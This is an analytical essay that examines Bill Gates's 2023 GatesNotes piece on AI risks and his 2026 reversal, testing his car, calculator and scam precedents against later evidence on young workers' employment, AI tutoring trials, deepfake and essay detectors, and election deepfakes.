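# Bill Gates's 2023 essay "The risks of AI are real but manageable"

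## What Gates wrote in July 2023 and how it was received

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and later a philanthropist, published *The risks of AI are real but manageable* on his website, GatesNotes, on 11 July 2023. He argued that societies had coped with the dangers of cars, personal computers and the internet, and could cope with those of artificial intelligence (AI) in similar ways. He discussed five harms that he thought had already arrived or soon would: deepfakes, cyberattacks, job losses, biased or invented answers, and students who stop learning to write. He set aside superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Gates took back much of the reassurance in another essay, published on 26 August 2026. Axios reporters called that essay "strikingly sober" in *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026).

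### The months before the essay

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to *Bill Gates says ChatGPT will 'change our world'* (Bove, 2023), by February 2023 the chatbot's launch had pushed Google, Microsoft and other large companies to act, and Gates was already enthusiastic and did not think it put people's jobs at risk. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable system, and Gates published *The Age of AI has begun*, an essay which ranked AI with mobile phones and the internet.

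ChatGPT runs on large language models such as GPT-4. Such a model takes a text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The program picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers run an enormous amount of text through the model, have it predict each next word, and adjust its internal numbers to make the right word slightly more probable. They then train the model on people's judgements of sample answers so that it answers questions instead of only continuing text.

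Gates gives a simpler version, in which a model asked for the ingredients of pancakes "searches for chunks of text" that often go with those words. This is loose, because a model working on its own does not look anything up in stored documents; it keeps only the adjusted numbers from its training text. But his account does explain why these systems hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. The calculation favours likely wording, so a model can name a plausible hotel in Tanzania (Gates's example) that does not exist. A chatbot may also apologise for a typing error, though it typed nothing, because people often write such apologies after a correction.

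By the spring, people were publicly disputing how dangerous AI might become. In March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing anything more advanced than GPT-4. Gates rejected the idea within weeks, as Pringle reported in *'It won't solve the challenges'* (2023). On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought that AI threatened humanity's future. Although Gates had rejected the pause, he is listed as a signatory under the Center's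 *Statement on AI Risk*.

Gates had a stake in AI when he wrote the essay. He had left Microsoft's board in 2020, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted, but he still owned part of the company. *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) reported that Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI and that Gates himself had worked with OpenAI since 2016.

### The argument

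Gates begins with people's worries about what happens to those who lose their jobs to a machine, whether AI could sway an election, and what would happen if a future AI wanted to get rid of humans. He answers by comparing AI in 2023 to cars before seat belts. The first crash came soon after the first cars, but "we didn't ban cars"; governments brought in speed limits, safety standards, driving licences and laws against drunk driving.

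Gates returns to three themes in the rest of the essay. Many of AI's problems have a historical precedent, so people can learn from what worked before. AI can help manage many of these problems. Governments will have to adapt old laws and pass new ones, as they did when fraud moved online.

He then takes the five risks in turn. Deepfakes (realistic audio, images or video of a person made or altered with AI) could let a scammer imitate a kidnapped child's voice, or show voters on election morning a fake video of a candidate robbing a bank. AI will speed up the search for software flaws and make fraudulent messages more convincing, and governments may race one another to build cyberweapons. Some workers will need support and retraining, although Gates expects AI in the next few years mainly to make people more efficient at their current jobs. Models repeat prejudices in their training text,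 such as the assumption that doctors are men, and generate false claims. Students can hand in essays that a chatbot wrote, and educational software may help motivated students most, widening the gap between them and the rest.

His three themes do not bear equally on all five:

| Risk | Precedent | AI as remedy | Laws and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Email users learned to distrust the "Nigerian prince" | AI detectors, software that tries to tell whether AI made a text, sound or video; Intel and the US defence research agency DARPA are at work on them | Clear law on which deepfakes are legal and how to label them |
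| Cyberattacks | Nuclear non-proliferation | Security teams use AI to find and fix flaws before criminals do | A global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Job losses | Word processors changed office work without ending it | None | Support and retraining from governments and employers |
| Bias and hallucination | None | Models that learn to tell fact from fiction and to correct for their own assumptions | No specific law; companies should minimise bias, and users should check |
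| Students' writing | Pocket calculators in the 1970s and 1980s | AI detectors for teachers; AI-written articles for pupils to fact-check | No specific law; developers should build software that reaches unmotivated pupils |

The table has no precedent for machines that invent facts in fluent prose, the risk that owes most to how language models work, because Gates offers none. He relies instead on a technical forecast. Some researchers think hallucination is inherent in such models, but Gates disagrees and cites "promising work" at OpenAI. For jobs, he offers no AI remedy and relies on history and governments. He therefore depends more on the argument from precedent, the inference that people can manage AI's harms because they managed those of earlier technologies, for employment and schools than for the other risks. The precedents also differ in kind. Nuclear non-proliferation required a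 treaty and an inspectorate, while email users learned individually to spot scams.

Before discussing the five risks, Gates sets aside AI "that can learn any subject or task", whether it arrives in a decade or a century. This excludes more than superintelligence, since a machine could learn any task and still be no better at it than a person. He grants that a "super AI" with its own goals would raise profound questions, including whether to build it at all, but says that thinking about them should not crowd out the nearer dangers. This does not contradict the statement he signed in May. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had himself asked governments and companies to address immediate harms and the risk of extinction together.

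### How much Gates claims

The title can be read as a stronger claim than the essay makes. Gates argues that people are able to manage the risks, but he puts this modestly, writing that there are "more reasons than not to be optimistic". He does not say that the risks are small or already under control. He calls AI the most transformative innovation that anyone now living will see, expects a "bumpy transition" for workers, and writes that "We certainly have not solved the problem of misinformation and deepfakes."

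Gates also attaches a condition to the claim, that "we need to move fast". In his view, governments have to build up expertise so that they can write informed laws, and to decide how far to work with other countries. Companies have to protect privacy, keep the technology from criminals and terrorists, help their employees through the change and tell customers when they are dealing with a machine. The public has to follow the subject closely enough to debate it. He closes by returning to a line from his opening, "we have done it before", which he calls the best reason for confidence.

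Gates never says how much harm would still count as managed. He writes that people ended up better off with cars and computers "despite a lot of turbulence", so "manageable" leaves room for a good deal of damage along the way. On deepfakes, he expects an endless contest between forgers and detectors, and concludes, "It won't be a perfect success, but we won't be helpless either." His thesis is hard to refute by pointing to harm, because if things go badly he can reply that governments moved too slowly. To test it fairly, one has to check whether people took the steps he listed, and whether those steps worked where they did.

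### The first assessments

Several journalists left out Gates's qualifications. In Fortune on 13 July, Pringle wrote that Gates was "dismissing fears the technology could destroy humanity", and the technology site Thurrott likewise reported that he found such fears overblown. Gates had postponed the subject rather than dismissed it, though his opening partly explains the misreading. He lists the AI that wants to get rid of humans alongside lost jobs and rigged elections, calls them all fair questions, and says there is good reason to think "we can deal with them". He doesn't set the first question aside until several paragraphs later. Pringle's headline, that Gates "likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons", exaggerates a narrower remark in which he cited non-proliferation as a model for restraining an arms race in cyberweapons. McKay's summary for the trade site Maginative kept a condition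 in its headline, *Bill Gates thinks AI's risks are manageable if we act responsibly*.

In CNN's *Bill Gates says AI risks are real but nothing we can't handle*, Kelly presented Gates as less worried than some other Silicon Valley executives. She cited the extinction statement as evidence of their worry and named Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, among its signatories. She did not mention that Gates had also signed it, which makes the contrast look sharper than it was. There was still a real contrast, since Gates had written that spring that the danger of a hostile machine was "no more urgent" than before the recent advances.

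The fullest of these early assessments, *Why Bill Gates Isn't Too Worried About the Risks of AI* (Henshall, 2023), appeared in TIME on the day the essay was published. Henshall did report the signature, and added that Gates "has a lot riding on the future of AI" through his holding in Microsoft. That is an objection to the author, since the shares Gates owns have no bearing on whether speed limits made roads safer. His interest matters more where he offers only his own judgement. The clearest case is hallucination, where he sets aside the researchers who disagree with him and points to OpenAI. He discloses in the essay that he funds an education non-profit whose tools he recommends, but he never mentions Microsoft or its investment in OpenAI. His opposition to a pause deserves the same caution, because a pause would have held back OpenAI in particular.

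Henshall also listed omissions. Gates wrote about bias in AI's answers but not about the workers who help build the systems. The firm Sama, under a contract with OpenAI, had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour for work in difficult conditions. Gates also did not mention copyright, although the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors had just sued OpenAI and Meta, accusing them of training models on their books without consent. These omissions do not weaken his argument about the five risks, and he had promised only to discuss the concerns he heard most often. They do weaken the broad claim in his title that the risks of AI are manageable. Low pay and disputed copying are harms that companies caused while making the technology, before any user had misused it, and of his three themes only the one about law could help with them.

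Henshall saw a similarity between Gates's hope that AI would remedy AI's harms and the thinking of AI developers. OpenAI had just announced a "superalignment" team, which planned to build AI systems that could help people control other systems much smarter than humans. The similarity helps place Gates in the debate, but it does not show whether such remedies work.

*Bill Gates isn't too scared about AI* (Williams, 2023), the MIT Technology Review newsletter of 12 July, included a short verdict by Williams's colleague Will Douglas Heaven. He found the optimism "refreshing after weeks of doomsaying" but complained that Gates "doesn't offer anything new". This is a weak criticism of the reasoning, since an old argument can be sound. It is a stronger criticism of the condition Gates attached, because if everything depends on acting fast, readers need to know which actions to take. Gates gives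 only one worked example for new law, the labelling of deepfakes. The rest of his programme names who is responsible and what they should aim for, but offers few measures and no dates.

Musk had been ruder about an earlier essay. He recalled his first meetings with Gates and wrote, "His understanding of A.I. was limited. Still is." Pringle repeated the remark in July and noted that Musk had founded his own AI company after signing the call for a pause. The remark does not weaken any step in Gates's reasoning.

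A reader with the username rsilvergun raised an objection that does address Gates's reasoning on the technology forum Slashdot (2023) on 16 July. The reader feared that AI could replace large parts of the job market in a society that expects people to work for their food, and added, "This isn't like buggy whip manufacturers." The car put makers of carriage whips out of work, but the car industry needed workers. If AI can also do the new jobs it creates, displaced workers have nowhere comparable to go, and the precedents Gates relies on most for employment no longer apply.

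## Cars, office software and calculators as guides to jobs and schools

Gates's argument from precedent has four steps:

1. Earlier technologies, such as cars and personal computers, did serious harm.
2. Rules and people's own adaptation made that harm tolerable.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that made this possible.
4. So people can manage the risks of AI too.

Gates gives examples of the harm earlier technologies caused and of the remedies, but his only support for the claim that AI resembles them is a comparison with cars before seat belts. He doesn't ask which features of cars allowed governments to make them safer, or whether AI shares those features. Without that, we can't tell from past successes how likely the next one is.

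### How long it took to make cars safer

American states began to regulate driving early. Connecticut set a speed limit in 1901, and New York outlawed drunk driving in 1910. But Congress did not let the federal government regulate vehicle safety until 1966, seventy years after the Duryea brothers started selling cars in Massachusetts. In 1984, New York became the first state to make drivers wear seat belts.

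In a 1999 review, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put road deaths at 18 per 100 million miles driven in 1925 and 1.7 in 1997. Federal road-safety figures give about 5.5 for 1966 and 1.2 for 2024. The rate fell by more than two thirds before the federal law, which suggests that state rules, better roads and more practised drivers caused much of the early decline. It has since fallen by more than three quarters, though the law's share of that decline is disputed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers in safer cars took more risks, cancelling out the benefit.

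Total traffic deaths, however, rose from about 21,000 in 1925 to about 51,000 in 1966 because Americans drove so much more each decade, and about 39,000 people still died in 2024. The history of cars supports the claim that rules and adaptation can reduce a technology's harm. It also suggests that this can take most of a century, and that a society may call a harm tolerable while it kills tens of thousands of people a year.

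Gates's essay also cites the decline of American manufacturing jobs. People had seen that shift coming too, and by his account they managed it badly. He wants governments and businesses to avoid "the kind of disruption in people's lives" that came with it.

### Whether AI is similar enough

One reason to doubt the resemblance is that AI changes faster. Legislators worked out the rules of the road over decades, and cars changed slowly enough for lawmakers to learn from earlier crashes. AI companies release new models every few months, so a rule may take effect after the system it was meant for has gone out of use. Another reason is that AI can affect more kinds of work. Cars put carriage makers out of business but didn't replace bookkeepers, whereas one language model can draft contracts, answer customers and write software.

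Car safety depended on trial and error. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that this approach cannot work against a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it.

Gates chose examples that turned out well. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 despite warnings from public health experts, and the government did not finish banning it for road cars until 1996. Social media is a more recent counterexample. Gates wrote in 2026 that people were only starting to understand its effects on young people.

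Gates's best reply is that he was writing about near-term risks. A fake video, an invented hotel or a copied essay does limited damage, and people can notice it and correct their behaviour. This answers most of the worry about irreversible errors, but he also mentions in passing that people may use AI to design bioterror attacks. The reply does not address speed or breadth, which matter most for employment, and Gates counted employment among the near-term risks.

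### Jobs: the 2023 forecast and the evidence

Gates predicted in 2023 that AI would change work about as much as the personal computer had, but less dramatically than the Industrial Revolution. He wrote that demand for teachers, nurses and carers would "never go away". If he is right, and AI at first mainly makes people more efficient, total employment should hold up while the work people do changes.

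In the best-known test, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) followed millions of workers month by month through September 2025, using records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do, and compared age groups within each. In the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 6 percent from late 2022, while employment of older workers rose 6 to 9 percent.

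To check whether the firms that employ many young programmers were simply having bad years, Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for anything affecting all of a firm's workers at a given time. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs still fell 16 percent relative to those in the least exposed jobs. The first version of the paper put the decline at 13 percent, according to its abstract, reprinted in *The AI Canaries in the Job Market* (2025).

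An August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), gave a figure of 19 percent, but on a simpler measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. With November 2022 set to 100, that puts the most exposed groups at 89 and the others at 110, a gap of 19 percent. The same measure gave a gap of 15 percent in July 2025, so the 19 percent is comparable with that figure, not with the 13 or 16 percent.

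The details of the update are consistent with AI affecting employment. The declines cluster in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it as an aid. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the declines. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and the ADP sample shows larger gaps than national surveys do. The estimates with firm-level controls have also become more sensitive to the exact method.

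Other researchers have found little or no effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. They compared the change in recent graduates' unemployment with the change among older graduates and among young people without degrees, and found no significant relative rise. They still found no significant increase that summer when they included people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed, although this made the graduates' rate nearly two percentage points higher. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

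These results conflict less than they appear to. A graduate who fails to find a programming job and goes to work in a shop is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data but counts as employed in a household survey. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that since late 2022 unemployment had risen more in occupations with higher AI exposure, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, which agrees with the payroll finding about hiring, but they were not losing jobs any faster.

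The disagreement over pay is harder to resolve. Edlich and Slok's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people asked Anthropic's Claude to do. It found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in heavily exposed occupations after 2023. The ADP researchers found changes in employment but almost none in base pay. The results may differ partly because job losses confined to workers under 26 barely change an occupation's total employment.

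By November 2026, the wave of AI layoffs some had predicted for the year had not come. Goldman Sachs considered it only delayed and expected employers to keep hiring and firing little for another year, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). So Gates's short-range forecast has held for the workforce as a whole. It looks worse for people trying to enter the workforce, and his remedy of retraining does not suit them well. Retraining does more for someone who has lost a job than for a 23-year-old who has just finished training for an occupation that has stopped recruiting beginners.

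### Why Gates gave up the comparison

Gates gave up his own comparison with earlier technologies before the data made it necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 he was naming job market disruption as one of AI's two main risks. In the August essay, he rejected the view that this transition would resemble earlier ones.

His reasons concern speed and breadth. Gates writes in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), a long extract in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, that the American move from farms to offices took several generations and that the new jobs required mental skills machines lacked. AI may now replace those skills. Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026) quotes him: "AI for the first time can replace and even exceed human cognition."

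He also withdrew the comparison with the PC, which he said took 20 years to change working life much. AI arrives on devices that people already own, and they can use it in ordinary language. He told The New York Times that AI will spread through the whole economy, so no industry will have much room for workers displaced from another (interview carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit*, 2026). The Slashdot reader who wrote about buggy whips had made nearly the same objection three years earlier.

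Gates grants that past breakthroughs created more jobs than they destroyed. He now rejects the third step of his old argument, that this record tells us much about AI. He is more confident in this new view than the evidence warrants. He cites the fall in young people's employment, but most of his case rests on a forecast that AI will become reliable enough to work unsupervised, and that companies will then have a strong financial incentive to let it. The employment figures so far neither confirm that forecast nor rule it out.

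### Taxing machines

Gates's 2026 proposals for jobs begin with a tax on robots and on AI tokens, the small units of text, often a word or part of one, that AI companies use to measure and bill for usage. American companies can deduct both wages and robots, but the tax rules favour robots because employers pay payroll tax only on wages and can usually deduct a robot's full price at once, even though it will last for years. Gates wants the new tax to slow the replacement of workers and to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. In a later interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, reported in The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026), he suggested defining a unit of labour and taxing it equally whether a person or a machine supplies it.

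Economists criticised an earlier version of the idea, a tax on robots, in 2017. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called it "profoundly misguided", according to Route Fifty's *Bill Gates' Idea for a Robot Tax Called 'Extremely Misguided'* (2017). He argued that many technologies save labour, including word processors and the kiosks that print boarding passes, and that there is no good reason to single out robots. He compared the tax to a trade barrier that makes a country poorer by keeping out cheaper ways of producing things. Bessen and Cianciolo (2017) agreed with Gates that displaced workers needed money for retraining, but argued that automation was creating more jobs than it destroyed, so taxing it would slow job growth.

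That last objection itself relies on precedent, so it fails if Gates is right that AI breaks with precedent. Summers's objection about efficiency does not rely on precedent, and Gates concedes it, but he thinks a richer society can afford "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed".

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, supports the robot tax but not the token tax. Tokens measure how much text a model processes, not how many people it replaces. Etzioni says a school class working through calculus with an AI tutor uses tokens continuously, while a model that replaces a 40-person call centre may use few. Gates says he would design the tax to spare uses in health and education, but someone would have to sort the uses. Etzioni adds that companies could avoid the tax by running models on their own machines or buying from abroad.

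Falling prices would also complicate a tax on AI use. The price of a given level of performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. Revenue from a percentage tax would have fallen with the price unless use grew as fast. A fixed charge of $1 per million tokens would have raised the price by 5 percent at the start of that period and multiplied it about fifteenfold at the end.

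### Reserving work for people

Gates's other proposal is to keep some work for humans even when machines can do it. He calls this "Human Reserved" and compares it to a nature reserve, where people could build roads but choose not to. His example is a robot telling a patient about an incurable disease. He traces the idea to the carers who looked after his father through Alzheimer's. In 2023 he had expected demand for such carers to continue without this kind of protection.

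Jobs could be reserved for people permanently or temporarily. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) gives childcare and jury service as candidates for permanent protection, and says factory workers late in their careers might need it temporarily. Even "in a very extreme form", Gates could not get the share of jobs reserved at first above 40 percent. He told GeekWire that reaching that number would involve shorter workdays and earlier retirement to spread the remaining work. He leaves open who would choose the jobs, how to stop companies from cheating, and what happens to trade with countries that automate the same work.

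Etzioni accepts reserving work for humans where human contact is the point of the job, but not where the aim is to protect workers who have no alternative, because that makes the service more expensive and saves the job only temporarily. He also doubts that there are enough people to do care work. American home care aides earn a median of $34,900 a year, and official projections show about 765,000 openings a year through 2034. If the law reserves care for humans while workers are scarce, richer families will outbid the rest. Etzioni has an interest in the answer because he sits on the board of a company that sells an AI companion for old people, but the shortage is real.

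### Schools: calculators and chatbots

For schools, Gates used the pocket calculator as his precedent. Some teachers in the 1970s and 1980s feared that pupils would forget arithmetic, while others used the time saved to teach the reasoning behind it. Good evidence supports this precedent. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) combined the results of 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade (about age nine), where sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. Aimee Ellington (2003) reviewed 54 later studies and found that pupils who learned with calculators did better when they could also use them in tests, and generally no worse when they could not.

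The closest equivalent for AI is a randomized trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). In autumn 2023 they assigned whole classes to practise mathematics with a standard GPT-4 chatbot, a version designed as a tutor, or only their books and notes. All the students then sat an exam without help. During practice, students with the standard chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the standard chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than students who had practised without AI, and the tutor group scored about the same as those students.

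Both versions used the same model under different instructions. The tutor's instructions included the correct solution to each problem, common student mistakes, hints written by teachers and a rule against giving away the answer. The standard version had none of this. Students often just asked it for the answer, and about half of its answers were wrong. The trial cannot separate the effect of withholding answers from the effect of getting them right. Current models would make far fewer errors on school mathematics, but more reliable answers are also easier to copy without thinking.

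A calculator does only the step a pupil gives it, so the pupil still has to decide what to divide by what. A chatbot will also choose the method, which teachers left to pupils when they allowed calculators. The calculator is therefore a good precedent only for software that leaves the choice of method to pupils. Even the successful tutor in Turkey only avoided harm, since the large gains in practice did not carry over to the exam.

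Newer trials of purpose-built tutors are more encouraging. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor that led them through problems step by step. The students learned more than twice as much with the AI tutor, in less time, although the tests came straight after the lesson and did not measure how much they retained. In a trial by Google and the education company Eedi with 165 British secondary pupils, human tutors checked each message that an AI drafted. Pupils who had this help solved 66 percent of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61 percent for those who had human tutors alone. Google was testing its own model, and the sample was small.

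In his 2026 essay, Gates moves towards this distinction. He now fears that AI could lead to "people learning less" (quoted in Education Week's *Bill Gates’ Stark Warning on AI in Education*, 2026). He recommends tools that explain a new idea fully at first but later withhold the answer while the pupil works it out. He also cites a preliminary study that linked heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking, most strongly among young people. This link may only mean that people who think less critically rely on AI more.

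Gates's 2023 worry that software helps motivated students most has held up better than his calculator comparison. In *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), Laurence Holt reviewed studies of popular mathematics programs, including Khan Academy's, which Gates had recommended. The studies reported gains for students who used the programs as much as the makers advised, but only about 5 percent of students did. Having a teacher in the room may help more students benefit. In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) tested a six-week after-school course in which teachers guided pupils through English exercises with a GPT-4 chatbot. English scores rose by almost a quarter of a standard deviation compared with pupils who had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may come from the added hours. Pupils at every starting level improved. Girls, who had started behind boys, gained more than boys did, but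 pupils who started with the best marks also gained more than those who started with the worst.

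## Using AI against deepfakes, cyberattacks and its own errors

Gates had no precedent for hallucination and only a modest one for deepfakes. For these risks he relied on his second reason for optimism, that AI can help manage the problems it causes. Because both sides get the same tools, this works only if defenders gain at least as much from them as attackers do, and soon enough, a condition Gates did not state. Software that exposes a fake video the day after an election comes too late to protect voters. Gates himself made this point about timing in 2024, while discussing whether AI could enforce rules against misinformation: "if you catch it a day later the harm is done" (quoted in Fortune's *Bill Gates identifies the biggest burden being passed on to his children* (2024)).

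### Whether people can spot deepfakes

Gates gives two examples of deepfakes whose victims have little time to respond. In one, a parent hears a faked recording of their child claiming to have been kidnapped and is told to pay within ten minutes. In the other, a fake video of a candidate spreads on the morning of an election, and the campaign needs several hours to prove it false. He hoped that people would learn to be suspicious of deepfakes, as email users did with "Nigerian prince" scams, and that detection software would improve.

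Experiments suggest that looking or listening harder does not help much. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants, who told real from fake 55.5 percent of the time, which was not statistically different from the 50 percent expected from guessing. Training and other help raised the figure to about 65 percent. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) tested listeners who were not under the pressure of a call about a missing child. They took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 percent of the time, and recognised a clone as AI-made only about 60 percent of the time.

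The "Nigerian prince" emails told an absurd story, so people could spot the scam by taking a second look. A good voice clone gives no such clue, but a parent who gets a call in a child's cloned voice can still hang up and ring the child. People can learn that habit, and it doesn't depend on hearing a difference between the clone and the real voice.

Suspicion also helps liars. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024) found that politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation kept more support than those who stayed silent. These false denials worked when people had read about the scandal but not when they had watched it on video. They may start to work against video too if people learn to distrust it.

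### Whether software can

Intel's deepfake detector, which Gates cited, looks for the faint changes of colour that a pulse causes in the skin. When the BBC tested it in July 2023, the month of his essay, the detector caught nearly all the fakes but also labelled several real videos fake, especially pixelated ones. Clemens Seibold and colleagues (2025) found that newer deepfakes can carry over a heartbeat from the footage that drives them, though finer maps of blood flow might still reveal them as fake. Gates had predicted this kind of contest between forgers and detectors.

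In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The researchers, who included Oren Etzioni, the critic of Gates's token tax, scored freely available detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. One of the nine video detectors scored 0.96 on older test material but 0.63 on the new collection, where the other eight scored between 0.43 and 0.58.

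Commercial detectors did better, with the best classifying 78 percent of videos, 82 percent of images and 89 percent of audio correctly. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers had used commercial detectors to help decide which doubtful recordings were fake. However, the material was harder than average, because people often submitted items they could not judge themselves. Chandra and colleagues estimated that people with their analysts' training could reach at least 90 percent, based on how rarely the analysts disagreed. But the analysts traced clips to their sources and read fact-checkers' reports, which the campaign in Gates's example has no time to do.

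When fakes are rare, a detector with 78 percent accuracy will also flag mostly real videos. Suppose 100 of 10,000 videos are fake and the detector has the same error rate on real and fake ones. It will catch 78 fakes but also flag 22 percent of the 9,900 real videos, or 2,178, so only about one flagged video in 29 will be fake. A social network could not delete videos on that basis, though a journalist checking a single clip might find the result a useful hint.

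Detectors improved a great deal when the researchers trained them on part of the new collection. The best reached 75 percent on video and 86 percent on audio. But no one can gather such examples until the fakes are already circulating.

### Deepfakes in elections

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024), computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes that the magazine WIRED had collected from around the world that year. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that someone could have made content similar to the rest cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around that year's major elections. Neither figure includes fakes that nobody recognised.

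The closest real case to Gates's election-morning video occurred in Slovakia. Two days before the September 2023 election, a fake recording spread of a liberal party's leader who seemed to be discussing how to rig the vote. His party lost, and foreign newspapers blamed the recording. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik (2024) objected that many Slovak voters already trusted pro-Russian disinformation, and that nobody had shown how many votes the recording changed.

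By the US midterms of November 2026, AI-made political video was common. Campaigns and their allies had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). Some ads used AI only to replace stock footage, while others showed opponents saying things they had never said. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 percent did not disclose it.

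Spending on the ads does not show that they changed votes. Republican-affiliated groups produced about 90 percent of them, and the Republicans lost both houses of Congress, but nobody knows how the party would have done without the ads. Experiments are more informative. In one, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger (2025) showed Americans a fake video of a politician in a scandal. About 42 percent believed it, roughly as many as believed the same story in text or audio.

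Gates later told The Verge that people can type misinformation into a word processor, and that he wasn't sure AI "really changes the balance" except through deepfakes. The Decoder's *Bill Gates downplays AI's potential for spreading disinformation* replied that the danger lies in scale, since AI can produce persuasive falsehoods in bulk. The experiment suggests that even deepfakes may matter less than Gates thought, but it didn't test the effect of scale, because each participant saw only one fake.

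Deepfakes have so far harmed elections less than Gates feared, though detectors contributed little to this. Fraud is more worrying, because a forger needs to fool only one person. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues.

### Student essays

Gates also expected detectors to let teachers identify student essays written by a chatbot. OpenAI had released a detector in January 2023. By the company's figures, it recognised 26 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it for inaccuracy on 20 July, nine days after Gates's essay.

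Students writing in a second language were much more likely than others to face a false accusation of using AI. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors flagged 61 percent as AI-written, though they rarely flagged essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors measure how predictable each word is, because language models favour likely words, but people writing in a second language also tend to use common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the essays, the share flagged fell to 12 percent.

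By 2025 the best detectors of AI-written text had improved greatly. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025) tested several on nearly 2,000 human-written passages and AI-written counterparts, and the best, Pangram, made almost no errors on medium and long texts. Some people have also learned to recognize AI writing. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often used chatbots for writing to judge 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about one. This is stronger evidence for Gates's hope that people can learn to be suspicious than anything in the research on video.

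Some universities have stopped using AI detectors. Australian Catholic University dropped Turnitin's detector in March 2025. Most of the university's misconduct referrals the previous year had concerned AI, and investigators had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. Curtin University switched off the same tool at the start of 2026. Even a detector that wrongly flags only one human-written essay in 200 will flag 500 of every 100,000 such essays, and students accused on the basis of a score alone have nothing specific to rebut.

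### Cyberattacks: finding flaws and fixing them

Gates's proposal to use AI for defense looks most promising against cyberattacks. Finding a flaw in software requires searching the code for a situation its programmers did not foresee. Defenders and attackers do the same search, so a better search tool helps both.

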